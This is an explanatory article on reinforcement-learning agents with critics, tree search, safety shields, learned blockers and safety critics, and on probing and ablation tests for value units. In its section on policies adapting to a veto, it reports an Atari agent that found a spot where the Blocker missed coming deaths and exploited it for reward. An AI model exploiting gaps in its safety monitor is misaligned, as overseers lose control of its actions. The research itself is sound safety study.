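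The example assumes a network that compresses more than real ones do, and a critic that learns V(s) instead of Q(s,a). A critic that learned Q(s,a) would have to keep track of the defect, because accepting a defective part and rejecting it have different values. Still, the example shows that good decisions don't always require an estimate of how well things are going.

### Training without a critic

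A value network as large as the policy takes a lot of memory and compute, so some methods for training language models omit the value network. The best known is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and later used to train its reasoning model R1.

GRPO generates a group of answers to the same question, grades each one and uses the group's average grade in place of a critic's prediction. Suppose a model answers a maths problem ten times, and a checking program gives 1 point to each of the six correct answers. The average is 0.6, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.4, as in the earlier example, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6. The original form of GRPO then divides these advantages by the group's standard deviation, about 0.49 here, which gives +0.82 and −1.22. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets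 that answer's advantage.

If the ten answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method also requires many attempts from the same starting point, which is easy to arrange for a written question but much harder for a robot in a room.

A model trained with GRPO has no critic to which the four tests could apply. The group average was a number in the training program, and the checking program isn't part of the model either. This is good evidence that an agent can become skilled without a component that its designers trained to estimate value. The model could still have developed something similar by itself, as the value neurons that Xu and Yuksekgonul report might suggest.

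### Keeping the critic when the agent acts

Other designs keep the critic and let it help choose actions. In the simplest, the actor samples several actions, the critic estimates Q(s,a) for each, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate. Batch-constrained Q-learning, a 2018 method for learning from recorded data, works largely this way, using a network that imitates the recorded actions to propose new ones.

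On the Sokoban board from the first section, the actor might sample "up" three times and "right" once. The critic scores "up" at 10.0 and "right" at −0.3, so the agent goes up. If someone altered the critic, the actor would still propose the same moves, and only the choice among them would change.

But the critic only ranks the moves the actor samples. Suppose a badly trained actor gives "right" a probability of 0.9. All four samples will then be "right" about 66% of the time, and in those cases the agent will push the box into the corner despite the score of −0.3.

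A minimum score would turn the ranking into a veto. The agent could reject every candidate that scores below zero and sample more from the actor. Unlike a threshold on a Q-learner's own values, this would be useful, because the new samples can include actions that the critic has not yet scored.

A critic can also control how long the agent works on an action. POGP, which Salla and Stepputtis compare with their own method, is for policies that turn random noise into an action step by step. It predicts the value at each step and stops when further steps bring little gain. Proposition 4 doesn't hold for POGP, because different value predictions could make it stop at a different step and produce a different action.

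Using the predictions this way brought no clear advantage on four simulated walking and running tasks. POGP and the method of Salla and Stepputtis earned similar returns, for instance 330 and 325 on one task. POGP took 5.8 to 6.8 steps per action, and the other method took 4.2 to 5.3.

| Design | Rates candidate actions | Separable from the proposer | Used at decision time | Can block a candidate |
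|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic in its own network | No, only states | Yes | No | No |
| Critic that shares layers with the actor | No, only states | The output is, the shared layers are not | The output is not, the shared layers are | Not through its output |
| Group average instead of a critic | No critic to test | – | – | – |
| Critic that decides when to stop refining | Only stages of one action | Yes | Yes | No |
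| Critic that ranks sampled actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critic that ranks them and enforces a minimum score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using the critic left over from training as the judge can go wrong, as an example from Salla and Stepputtis shows. In a one-step task, an agent that refines once always picks an action worth 0, and an agent that refines twice always picks one worth 1. Each refinement has its own critic, but both critics learn from whatever reward the agent actually received. If the agent refined twice in 70% of its training attempts, both will predict 0.7.

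These predictions are correct as averages over the training attempts, and they work as a baseline for the actor. But the difference between them is zero, even though the second refinement is worth one point. An agent that used them to decide whether to refine again would calculate no gain from continuing, so it would stop, which is worth nothing.

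## Agents built with a judge: tree search and safety shields

In chess, even a critic that rates only states can compare moves, because the rules determine the position that follows each one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that compares moves this way, using its value estimates whenever it picks one. Its design includes a proposer and a judge. Agents that engineers have fitted with a safety veto also have both, and their judges can rule out an action completely.

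### How the search weighs a move

AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. The policy output gives every legal move a probability, called its *prior*, and the value output estimates how the game will end. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small recent system of this kind, which learned chess from scratch in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics cards. The system's value estimate runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

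Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts at the current position and follows the highest-scoring move at every step until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position. The program then passes the value back up the path, flipping the sign at every step because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other. Each move on the path gains one visit and an updated average value. This is the score that steers the search:

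score = Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior, n is its visit count, and N is the visit count of the position it starts from. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Braun uses 1.5, but the example below uses 1.

Suppose the policy gives a prior of 0.8 to a capture that wins a pawn and 0.2 to a quiet move. After ten visits, the capture has had eight and the quiet move two. The opponent has a strong reply to the capture, so its average value is −0.2, while the quiet move has an average of +0.5. Since √10 is about 3.16, the scores are:

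Capture: −0.2 + 0.8 × 3.16 / 9 ≈ 0.08

Quiet move: 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.16 / 3 ≈ 0.71

The next visit goes to the quiet move. If the two averages stayed the same, the 56 visits after that would also go to the quiet move, giving it 59 visits to the capture's 8. The capture would then get its ninth visit, because its exploration term keeps growing with √N while its own visit count does not change. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for the game of Go, ran 1,600 of these passes per move and then played the most-visited move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Under that rule, the program plays the quiet move.

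The search has overruled the policy only by degrees, cutting the capture's share of the visits from 80% to about 12% but never to zero. If a later visit found a good answer to the opponent's reply, the capture's average would rise and the program could still play it. The program also has to play some move, even if every move averages −0.9.

Resignation comes closer to a veto. During training, Braun's system resigns when a position is clearly lost, to save computing time, but plays some of these games out to check how often resigning would have been a mistake. However, resigning rejects every move at once, so it can't block one move while allowing another.

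The proposer can exclude a move more easily than the judge can. If a move has a prior of 0.001, its exploration term is still only about 0.03 after 800 visits to the position. In Braun's system, an unvisited move starts from a reduced version of the position's own value, so the search can easily finish without visiting a move with such a low prior. The program then never computes a value for the position that move leads to. Braun adds random noise to the priors during training, partly so that the program tries different continuations.

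The search passes the information test, since the value output rates the positions that candidate moves lead to, and the program uses these ratings at decision time. It only partly passes the separability test. An engineer could replace the value output without changing the priors, but both outputs use the same 14 blocks of layers. Training ties them together further, because the policy learns to predict how the search distributes its visits. If the search keeps moving visits from captures to quiet moves in a certain kind of position, the policy will start to propose the quiet moves itself.

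### How well the policy plays alone

Braun measured how much the search adds by playing the trained network against Stockfish 13, a conventional chess engine, with fixed limits on how many positions Stockfish could examine. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher scores about ten times as many game points as the opponent.

| Searches per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 |
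| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The search adds nearly 1,600 points here, and half of that gain comes from the first hundred passes. Removing the search removes both the value estimates and the ability to look ahead, so the gain reflects both and doesn't measure the judge alone.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating the two. It tests AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design, with only the policy, only the value output, and both in a search of 400 passes. The value-only player tries every legal move, rates each resulting position and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) repeats the policy-only and value-only tests on a newer Leela network. It anchors its ratings to the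 earlier paper's, so the rows from these two papers are roughly comparable with each other, but not with Braun's.

| Network | Policy only | Value only | Both, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela, older network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

In all three networks, the judge alone plays better than the proposer alone. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because it looks one move ahead and evaluates every legal move. Monroe and colleagues put its computation at about 20 times that of the policy-only player. Still, a good proposer can play well without the judge. The Chessformer policy, with a single evaluation per move, is only 96 points below AlphaZero with 400 passes of search.

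The strength of these policies in human terms is less clear. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) notes that one searchless program is rated 2,895 against people in online blitz games but 2,299 in a tournament against other programs. The paper therefore avoids the word "grandmaster".

They also argue that training a policy to imitate a search doesn't quite train it to play without one, because the policy learns to spread probability over the moves worth examining. That helps a search, but a player without one needs to rank the best move first. They therefore trained the Chessformer policy further by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on tactical puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved more at puzzles but lost about 260 Elo points.

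Something like overruling may even happen inside the policy. Miłosz and colleagues describe earlier work by Sandmann and colleagues, who tested a smaller Leela network on puzzles with a single winning move. The middle layers often computed that move, but the final layer then ranked a safer one above it. Changing the activations reversed this in most of the cases. This looks like demotion rather than blocking, because when the Chessformer policy fails a puzzle, the solution is its second choice 71% of the time. A network can also learn to plan without a search program, as the Sokoban network in a later section does.

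### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield, which blocks actions that could break a safety rule. They compute it from the rule, written in a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and a simplified model of what the environment can do.

The main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds.

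The method treats this as a game between the agent and the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible results are in this set. The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The shield therefore acts several seconds before the level could reach that point. On the Sokoban board, a shield that enforced a rule against pushing boxes into empty corners would block the push to the right.

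Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rules as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it blocks an action only if, under the model, no later choices could guarantee that the agent avoids a violation. The norm-following agent from the first section has no such guarantee, because every action available to it may break some norm.

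A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the action the agent has chosen and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a trained policy that cannot be retrained. The agent can instead give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield passes the highest-ranked safe one, so that it doesn't choose on the agent's behalf.

The researchers tested shielding in four settings, including a driving simulation, where a DQN agent without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing its score. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only version of the agent that found the best route gave its shield a ranking of three actions and received no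 penalty when the shield corrected it.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their shields is that someone has to write a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates this model from the environment in a single call for a set of small grid worlds, so the user doesn't have to write or read it. The user can also set an acceptable probability of failure. This helps in one test case, a slippery cliff next to lava, where a shield that tolerates no risk might block nearly every useful step. The tool only works on environments that already exist as code, so it can't generate a model of a real kitchen or street.

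### A blocker trained on a person's interventions

A person can often recognise a disaster without being able to write a rule for it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) therefore describes a veto trained on human decisions. A researcher watched an untrained agent play an Atari game in slow motion for 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to predict these decisions from the screen image and the proposed action. The Blocker replaced the researcher for the rest of the agent's training.

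The Blocker scores each action by how likely it is to be catastrophic and blocks those above a threshold. The team set the threshold low because letting one catastrophe through was worse than blocking some harmless actions. In one version, the agent chooses again after a block, and the Blocker always passes the action with the lowest score so that the agent is never stuck. This version would therefore pass an action even if all of them were catastrophic.

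The researchers had to invent the catastrophes, since nothing in an Atari game really matters. They picked ones that the agent can avoid at the last moment:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

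Without any oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

The most useful comparison is with an agent that got the same penalties after the human phase but no longer had its actions blocked. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could win in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. The agent still caused catastrophes at a low rate. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it stops getting experience there, and further training can gradually undo what it learned. In an agent that had mastered Pong, the probability of the catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

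They confirmed this by counting how often the agent with the Blocker *tried* to enter the zone, which was 0.012 times per game. When they stopped all further learning, the rate fell to 0.003, and when the agent also always took its most probable action, it fell to zero. This is a good argument for a separate veto in an agent that keeps learning, because further learning can undo what the policy has learned, while a frozen Blocker stays the same.

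The Pong Blocker also worked as a separate component, blocking every catastrophe when the team attached it to agents with other designs, including one they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Later work with robots has mostly relied on a person to intervene, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). In that paper, a learned intervention agent decides when to take over, chooses the correction and then returns control, with a person as a last resort. Unlike the Blocker, which stops learning once it replaces the human, this agent keeps learning alongside the policy.

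### Safety critics

A Blocker recognises actions that a person would stop, while a safety critic predicts failure from the agent's own experience and so can detect dangers that are still some steps away. The method in *Learning to be Safe* needs only a signal that marks failures after they happen, such as a robot falling over.

The critic learns in the same way as a Q-learner, with failures in place of rewards. If the current state is a failure, its output should be 1. Otherwise it should be:

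Q_safe(s,a) = γ × average of Q_safe(s′,a′)

Here a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. The veto acts after the policy computes its probabilities and before the agent chooses an action. Like the masks described earlier, it sets the probability of a blocked action to zero and raises the others in proportion.

The agent has to fail during training so that the critic can learn to predict failure, so training has two phases. The critic first learns in a setting where failures do no harm, such as a simulation. The agent then learns its real task with the critic's veto in place. The critic has to rate each action on the assumption that the agent will act carefully afterwards. If it learned from a reckless agent's experience, it would rate even cautious actions as dangerous, because reckless ones usually followed. The researchers therefore train it on the behaviour of the policy with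 the veto switched on. They report substantially fewer failures and faster learning than with earlier methods in simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling an object with a robot hand.

The discount γ makes the critic understate the probability of distant failures. If γ is 0.9 and an action makes failure certain in 22 steps, the critic outputs 0.9²², or about 0.098, so a veto with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action. By the time the output exceeds the limit, the agent may have no safe action left. The water-tank shield avoids this problem because it checks whether the agent can stay safe forever.

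*FAITH* (2026) extends learned vetoes to high-dimensional systems. To test whether a trained filter works with a new policy, the researchers froze the filter and trained a new PPO policy whose actions passed through it. The safety rate was 99.98% in one environment and 100% in another, about the same as when the policy and filter learned together. In a separate comparison, the safety rate without a filter was 21.53%.

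| Design | Rates candidate actions | Separable from the proposer | Used at decision time | Can block a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Yes, by the positions they lead to | The outputs are, the shared layers are not | Yes | No |
| Shield | Only as safe or unsafe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blocker | Yes, by how likely a person would be to stop them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety critic | Yes, by risk of failure | Yes, though it learns from the policy's behaviour | Yes | Yes |

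### When the judge is wrong

The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the inflow to the tank could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. Once the environment does something the model rules out, the shield lets every later action through. This is because the method counts such behaviour as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

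A learned judge is less reliable in situations that its training examples don't cover. Braun describes an earlier version of the chess system that, to save computing time, left the last part of long games out of most of its training and searched those positions less. The network got little training in finishing games it was winning, so more games reached the length limit. The system scored these games with a value from a shallow search, and the network then learned from those unreliable results, and so partly from its own mistakes. At the worst point, between 27% and 32% of games reached the limit, and more than a third of new training positions had such a result.

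An inaccurate judge can also overrule a correct proposal. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a case where AlphaZero's policy picks a winning move while its value output predicts a loss. A search that relied on that value would shift its visits to other moves until it searched deep enough to reach the win.

Getting better examples takes human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time per decision, the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and the number of frames the person has to watch for each catastrophe. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or a little over four hours. The figure was low because an untrained agent constantly heads for the forbidden zone. If the agent had already learned to avoid it, the person would have to watch about 100,000 frames per catastrophe, and training the same Blocker would take 110 days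 of human time.

### When the policy adapts to the veto

A policy trained with a veto learns to act in an environment that includes the veto. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss what reward an agent should get when the shield replaces its action. If it gets the reward for the replacement, it has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. If it gets a penalty, it will tend to avoid unsafe actions, but this isn't guaranteed. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. The harvesting agent from the section on Q-values had the same problem when Huang and Ontañón removed its mask.

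*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which compares several ways of overriding unsafe actions, concludes that training an agent with an override always risks making the agent dependent on it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports an extreme case. Its agents control simulated machines and choose how long to wait between control signals, where longer waits are better. When the researchers fixed the waiting time for a pendulum and let the agent learn only the control signal, the override took over on 80.6% of steps.

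The same paper shows why designers accept the risk. The veto made a better policy possible. Without the override, the full agents managed shorter waits on all three machines, with a drop from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a pole on a cart. *FAITH* reports a similar benefit from training with the filter. A policy that did not train through the filter earned less reward because it had never adapted to having its actions changed. It also proposed more unsafe actions, which may have made the filter harder to train.

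Adaptation becomes dangerous when the reward favours what the veto is meant to prevent. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level than by going on to the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the coming death, and repeatedly died there. It came across this gap through random exploration, not by targeting the Blocker, and the reward reinforced the behaviour. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

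The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the Blocker's training data, and the retrained version cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. But someone had to notice the problem first. The Pong Blocker kept working even against an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone, probably because the zone is so simple that the training examples covered it completely.

### Part of the agent, or part of its surroundings?

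Unlike the search, shields, Blockers and safety critics can block an action. But a judging component also has to be part of the agent, and a veto that engineers attach from outside may not qualify.

Mathematically, a shield can be treated as part of the environment or as part of the agent. To prove that a shielded agent still learns properly, Alshiekh and colleagues merge the shield with the environment into a new environment in which unsafe actions don't exist. In simple cases, nothing the learner observes distinguishes this from an ordinary environment with no shield. Saunders and colleagues likewise note that blocking in effect changes the rules of the game. If the Pong Blocker replaces each move into the forbidden zone with a move up, it affects play in much the same way as a solid ledge at that height, which would be part of the game and not the player. It is equally valid to treat the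 veto as the last step in the agent's choice and include it in the agent's values.

A veto can be part of an agent even if it runs as separate code that engineers wrote. AlphaZero's search is separate, hand-written code, but hardly anyone would say that AlphaZero is just the network.

A better guide is how much the rest of the agent depends on the part. Braun's policy learned from the search's results and loses nearly 1,600 points without the search, so it makes sense to treat the two as one player. The Pong Blocker works on agents it wasn't trained with, and an agent can still play Pong without it, so it is more like a guard rail. A safety critic falls between the two because it predicts what will happen if one particular policy continues, although the frozen filter in *FAITH* also worked with a new policy.

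On this view, a veto can become part of an agent over time. A policy that never learned to avoid unsafe actions, because a shield always blocked them, can't act safely without the shield. In the pendulum case, counting the override as part of the environment would leave little of the agent to describe.

A robot sold with a safety shield has a veto, because the shield is part of the robot. The designs in this section can't show whether reinforcement learning produces a judge by itself, since engineers put the judge in every one of them.

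## How to test for a judging component in a trained network

Engineers who fit an agent with a shield know which code to switch off, but a judge that arose through training would be an unlabelled group of units that a researcher would first have to find. Researchers usually look for units that carry information about value, remove them, then change their activations more selectively, and finally trace the connections from them to the action.

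### Looking for value with a probe

Suppose a researcher has a network like the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues. They run it on many boards, record the 2,048 memory values of one layer at each step, and label each step with the return that followed. They then fit a linear probe:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈ + b

The h terms are the activations, and fitting sets the weights w and the constant b. With this many weights, a probe can usually match 2,000 labels perfectly even if the labels are random, so the researcher has to score it on boards not used in the fitting.

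A good score still doesn't show that the network computes value. The probe may be relying on information already visible on the board, such as how many boxes are on their targets. To check this, the researcher fits the same kind of probe to the raw board and another to the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture. If the probe explained 80% of the variation in return with the trained network, 74% with the untrained network and 70% with the raw board, training would have added only 6 percentage points.

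The choice of labels also matters, because the return from a position measures V(s), which doesn't rate the candidate moves. To look for such a rating, the researcher can restart the game from the same position once for each move, force that move, let the agent play on, and use the return as the label. The probe then has to give the push into the corner a lower value than the step up on the same board.

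A unit may also track something that only correlates with value. Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, trained mice and actor-critic agents to steer an object into a reward zone in the middle of a square arena. Value in this task depends on how soon the object will arrive, so a unit that responds to the object's position can look like a value unit. The researchers therefore made one half of the zone more rewarding than the other. The units' preferred positions shifted towards the more rewarding half, which sensitivity to position alone would not explain.

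Their count of value neurons in the mice shows why a comparison with chance is necessary. Of the neurons sensitive to position, 22.9% matched the value function, but 17.9% would have matched by chance.

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is there, as with the separate actors that Garcin and colleagues examined.

### How slow drift produces false value neurons

Neuroscientists have looked for value in the brain in much the same way. Many reported "action-value neurons" in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward. The firing of such a neuron tracks the value of one action but not of the other. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that neurons unrelated to the task can pass the usual test.

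They simulated a learner that repeatedly chose between two actions. Each action's chance of reward stayed fixed for a block of trials and then changed, so the learner's Q-values rose and fell slowly. They also simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random. The usual test classed 42% of the drifting neurons as action-value neurons, when slightly less than 10% should have passed by chance. The test also passed 42% of the simulated neurons that did follow an action value.

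Real neurons from unrelated experiments also passed the test. When the researchers compared recordings with the simulated learner's values, 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex passed, as did 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats.

The test goes wrong because it treats every trial as independent. Two slowly changing signals can easily rise together for fifty trials by chance, and the test counts this as fifty separate agreements. Longer experiments don't help, and they are expected to make the problem worse for neurons whose activity drifts randomly. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical 2021 demonstration in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

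One remedy is to compare a neuron's correlation with the values from its own session against its correlations with values from other sessions. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this comparison to earlier recordings from rats, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

A frozen network's parameters don't drift, but a unit can still correlate with value just because both rise during an episode. For example, a unit that counts steps will rise steadily, and so will value as the agent nears the end of a level. The researcher can detect this by pairing activations from one level with values from another. If the unit only counts steps, it will match those values almost as well as the values from its own level.

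Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also found that neurons that encode the policy can be mistaken for action-value neurons. They simulated a learner that adjusted its probability of choosing an action without computing any Q-values, and neurons whose activity tracked this probability. The test classed 38% of them as action-value neurons. Such a neuron correlates with both action values, in opposite directions, but noise often hides one of the correlations, and the test then classes the neuron as if it correlated with only one value.

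The researchers' solution is to test whether a neuron's activity correlates with both the sum and the difference of the two action values. If both values vary by the same amount, Q₁ + Q₂ is uncorrelated with Q₁ − Q₂. A neuron that follows Q₁ alone correlates with both, while a policy neuron should correlate only with the difference. When the chances of reward were mixed at random from trial to trial, 32% of the true action-value neurons passed this test, along with 5% of the policy neurons and 0.2% of the drifting neurons.

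In a Sokoban network, a unit that represents "about to step up" can be mistaken for one that represents the value of that move. Its activity will correlate with that value, Q(s, up), because the agent usually steps up when that is a good move. A researcher can check which of the two the unit represents by comparing boards on which the network gives "up" the same probability but the move has different values.

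Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* with a new analysis of their earlier recordings, including 2,613 neurons from eight areas of the rat brain. They argue that comparison with other sessions can be too strict a test. Their sessions all used the same four pairs of reward probabilities, and the better side changed with every block, so the values in one session often correlated with those in another.

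They therefore added other tests, including two that scramble a neuron's signal while preserving the strength of its slow and fast fluctuations. In those two tests, the number of action-value neurons was above chance in every area except one part of the striatum. Comparison with other sessions gave somewhat lower numbers, but these were still above chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

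There is good evidence that some neurons carry action-value signals, though fewer do than older tests suggested. Many of these neurons also carry other signals. Depending on the brain area, about 26% to 63% of the neurons that tracked an action value also tracked the sum of the two values. Searching a trained network for units that encode only value could therefore miss value signals spread across many units that have other roles.

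Large studies have since begun to include precautions against drift. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, for example, uses artificial sessions to work out how much correlation would appear by chance.

### Value for learning and value for acting

Even if a value signal is real, it may serve only to train the agent, as the critic's output does. This possibility has led neuroscientists to dispute whether animals learn values and use them to choose actions, or adjust their action probabilities directly, as policy-gradient methods do. Some researchers prefer the policy-gradient account because it seems not to need values at all.

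*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) argues that policy-gradient methods still need value estimates for learning. The learner needs an estimate of an action's Q-value to know how far to change that action's probability. The simplest policy-gradient method uses the observed return as the estimate, then discards it. This is often hard to see in laboratory tasks because each choice ends with an immediate reward, so reward and value are the same number.

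Their paper is a theoretical argument with no new data, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. Both kinds of learner generally arrive at the same best policy, and in some cases even one's way of learning can be translated into the other's. Skilled behaviour therefore doesn't show which kind an animal is, and a value signal in its brain is compatible with both.

*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) draws a similar distinction in answering critics of value-based theories. One of the critics' examples is rock, paper, scissors, where the best policy plays each move a third of the time. These probabilities specify how to act, but the value of a move can't be read from them. Sripada replies that a policy-gradient learner still compares outcomes on a single scale of value, but does so during learning, not at the moment of decision. A judge has to work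 at the moment of decision, so the comparison Sripada describes does not count as one.

Data can sometimes favour one account over another. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward. Both models had the same number of adjustable parameters, and the policy-learning model fitted the mice's behaviour significantly better than the value-learning model. This result applies only to these two models on one task, and it doesn't show whether the mice's brains also estimated value for some other purpose.

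Fox and Loewenstein think the whole learning algorithm should count as the agent. This makes sense for an animal, which learns and acts with the same brain. But engineers can stop a network's learning and keep only the policy, so the trained network may not contain values even though the training program needed them.

A researcher should also stop all learning before removing any part of the network. In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, a separate value network made learning much more reliable, but the trained system could do its tasks without it. If a researcher removed such a part while learning continued, performance might slowly get worse, and the researcher could mistake the part for a judge.

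### Removing the suspected units

The simplest ablation sets the chosen units to zero, which may do more damage than intended. If a unit normally outputs between 5 and 7, later layers have never received a zero from it, and their response may have nothing to do with what the unit encodes. Zero can also be a meaningful output. If a low output from a judge means "block", zeroing the judge will stop the agent from doing anything.

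Replacing each output with its average, 6 in this case, keeps it in the normal range while removing the variation that carries information. But the averages together can form a combination that never occurs in normal use. For example, if two units alternate so that each is on half the time and never with the other, replacing both with their averages sets both to half strength at once.

Resampling avoids this by replacing the outputs of all the chosen units with those they produced on another board, picked at random. These values did occur together, but they may conflict with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original board. They also bring in the network's judgement of the other board, so the researcher has to repeat the test with many boards.

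Whatever the method, the researcher should compare the effect of removing the value units with the effect of removing equally many random units from the same layer. They should repeat the random removal many times, because some random sets will matter more than others. They should also remove units that a probe selected for an unrelated quantity, such as the agent's position. If the agent plays just as badly without its position units, its failure without the value units is weak evidence for a judging component.

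An early study shows how much ablation results can vary. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) wrote that they knew of no earlier work that had used ablation to interpret deep reinforcement-learning agents. They tested actors with two hidden layers, of 400 and 300 units, that had learned three control tasks involving swinging up or balancing a pole or pendulum. They zeroed 5% to 90% of a layer at a time, in blocks of neighbouring units.

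On average, ablating larger blocks of units lowered the return more. But when the task was to balance a pole that starts upright, ablating up to half of the first layer generally had no effect. When the task was to swing a pole up on a cart, ablating a block of 20 units in the first layer usually made little difference, but ablating either of two particular blocks made the agent fail. Some ablations raised the return.

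Adjacent units in this kind of layer have no special relationship, so these blocks were close to random samples. A researcher who had chosen one of the two harmful blocks for its link to value could easily have taken the failure as proof of a judging component.

Meyes and colleagues suggest that some units were unnecessary or duplicated others, and that some may have worked against each other, which would explain the improvements. They also warn that results from one kind of agent on three tasks may not apply elsewhere. They measured how well the damaged agents performed and how their activations changed, but not which actions the agents considered and rejected, so the study couldn't have identified a veto.

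Suhaimi and colleagues chose which units to silence by function. The more value units they silenced in their agent, the worse it performed, and the same was true of policy units. The agent evidently relied on both groups, but these declines can't show that one group judged what the other proposed.

Their experiment on mice is a good example of controls. Suppressing one region of the cortex with light reduced the mice's success rate to 77% of normal, while suppressing either of two other regions had no significant effect. The light itself did not affect mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

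### The signature of a veto

Removing a judge should release the actions it was blocking and leave the proposals as they were. An invented example shows what to measure.

An agent makes 1,000 decisions, each from a saved position. Its proposer offers a bad action in 300 of these decisions. The judge allows every good action and blocks 90% of the bad ones, and the agent waits for one step after each block. The agent therefore carries out 700 good actions and 30 bad ones, and waits 270 times.

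The researcher removes the judge and runs the same decisions again. The proposer still produces 300 bad actions, and the agent now carries out all of them, so the rate of bad actions rises from 3% to 30%. The 270 extra bad actions occur in exactly the positions where the agent used to wait. The other 730 decisions don't change.

The reverse test damages the proposer and leaves the judge intact. Suppose 60% of proposals are now bad. A separate judge should still block nine in ten of those, so the agent would carry out bad actions on 6% of all proposals. The last row of the table shows general damage, which makes the proposals worse, halves the rate at which the judge blocks bad actions, and makes it block a fifth of the good ones.

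| Intervention (invented figures) | Bad actions proposed | Share of these blocked | Bad actions carried out | Good actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 90% | 3% | 70% |
| Judge removed | 30% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Proposer damaged | 60% | 90% | 6% | 40% |
| General damage | 50% | 45% | 27.5% | 40% |

All three interventions would probably make the agent solve fewer levels, so a fall in performance doesn't show that the agent has a veto. The share of bad actions carried out isn't enough either, because general damage raises it to 27.5%, nearly as high as removing the judge does. Removing only the judge differs from the other two interventions in that it leaves the share of bad proposals at 30%.

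The reverse test can mislead because a damaged proposer may produce strange actions that the judge never encountered in training. The judge may then fail to block them even if it is fully separate. Inserting ordinary bad proposals and counting how many get through is safer.

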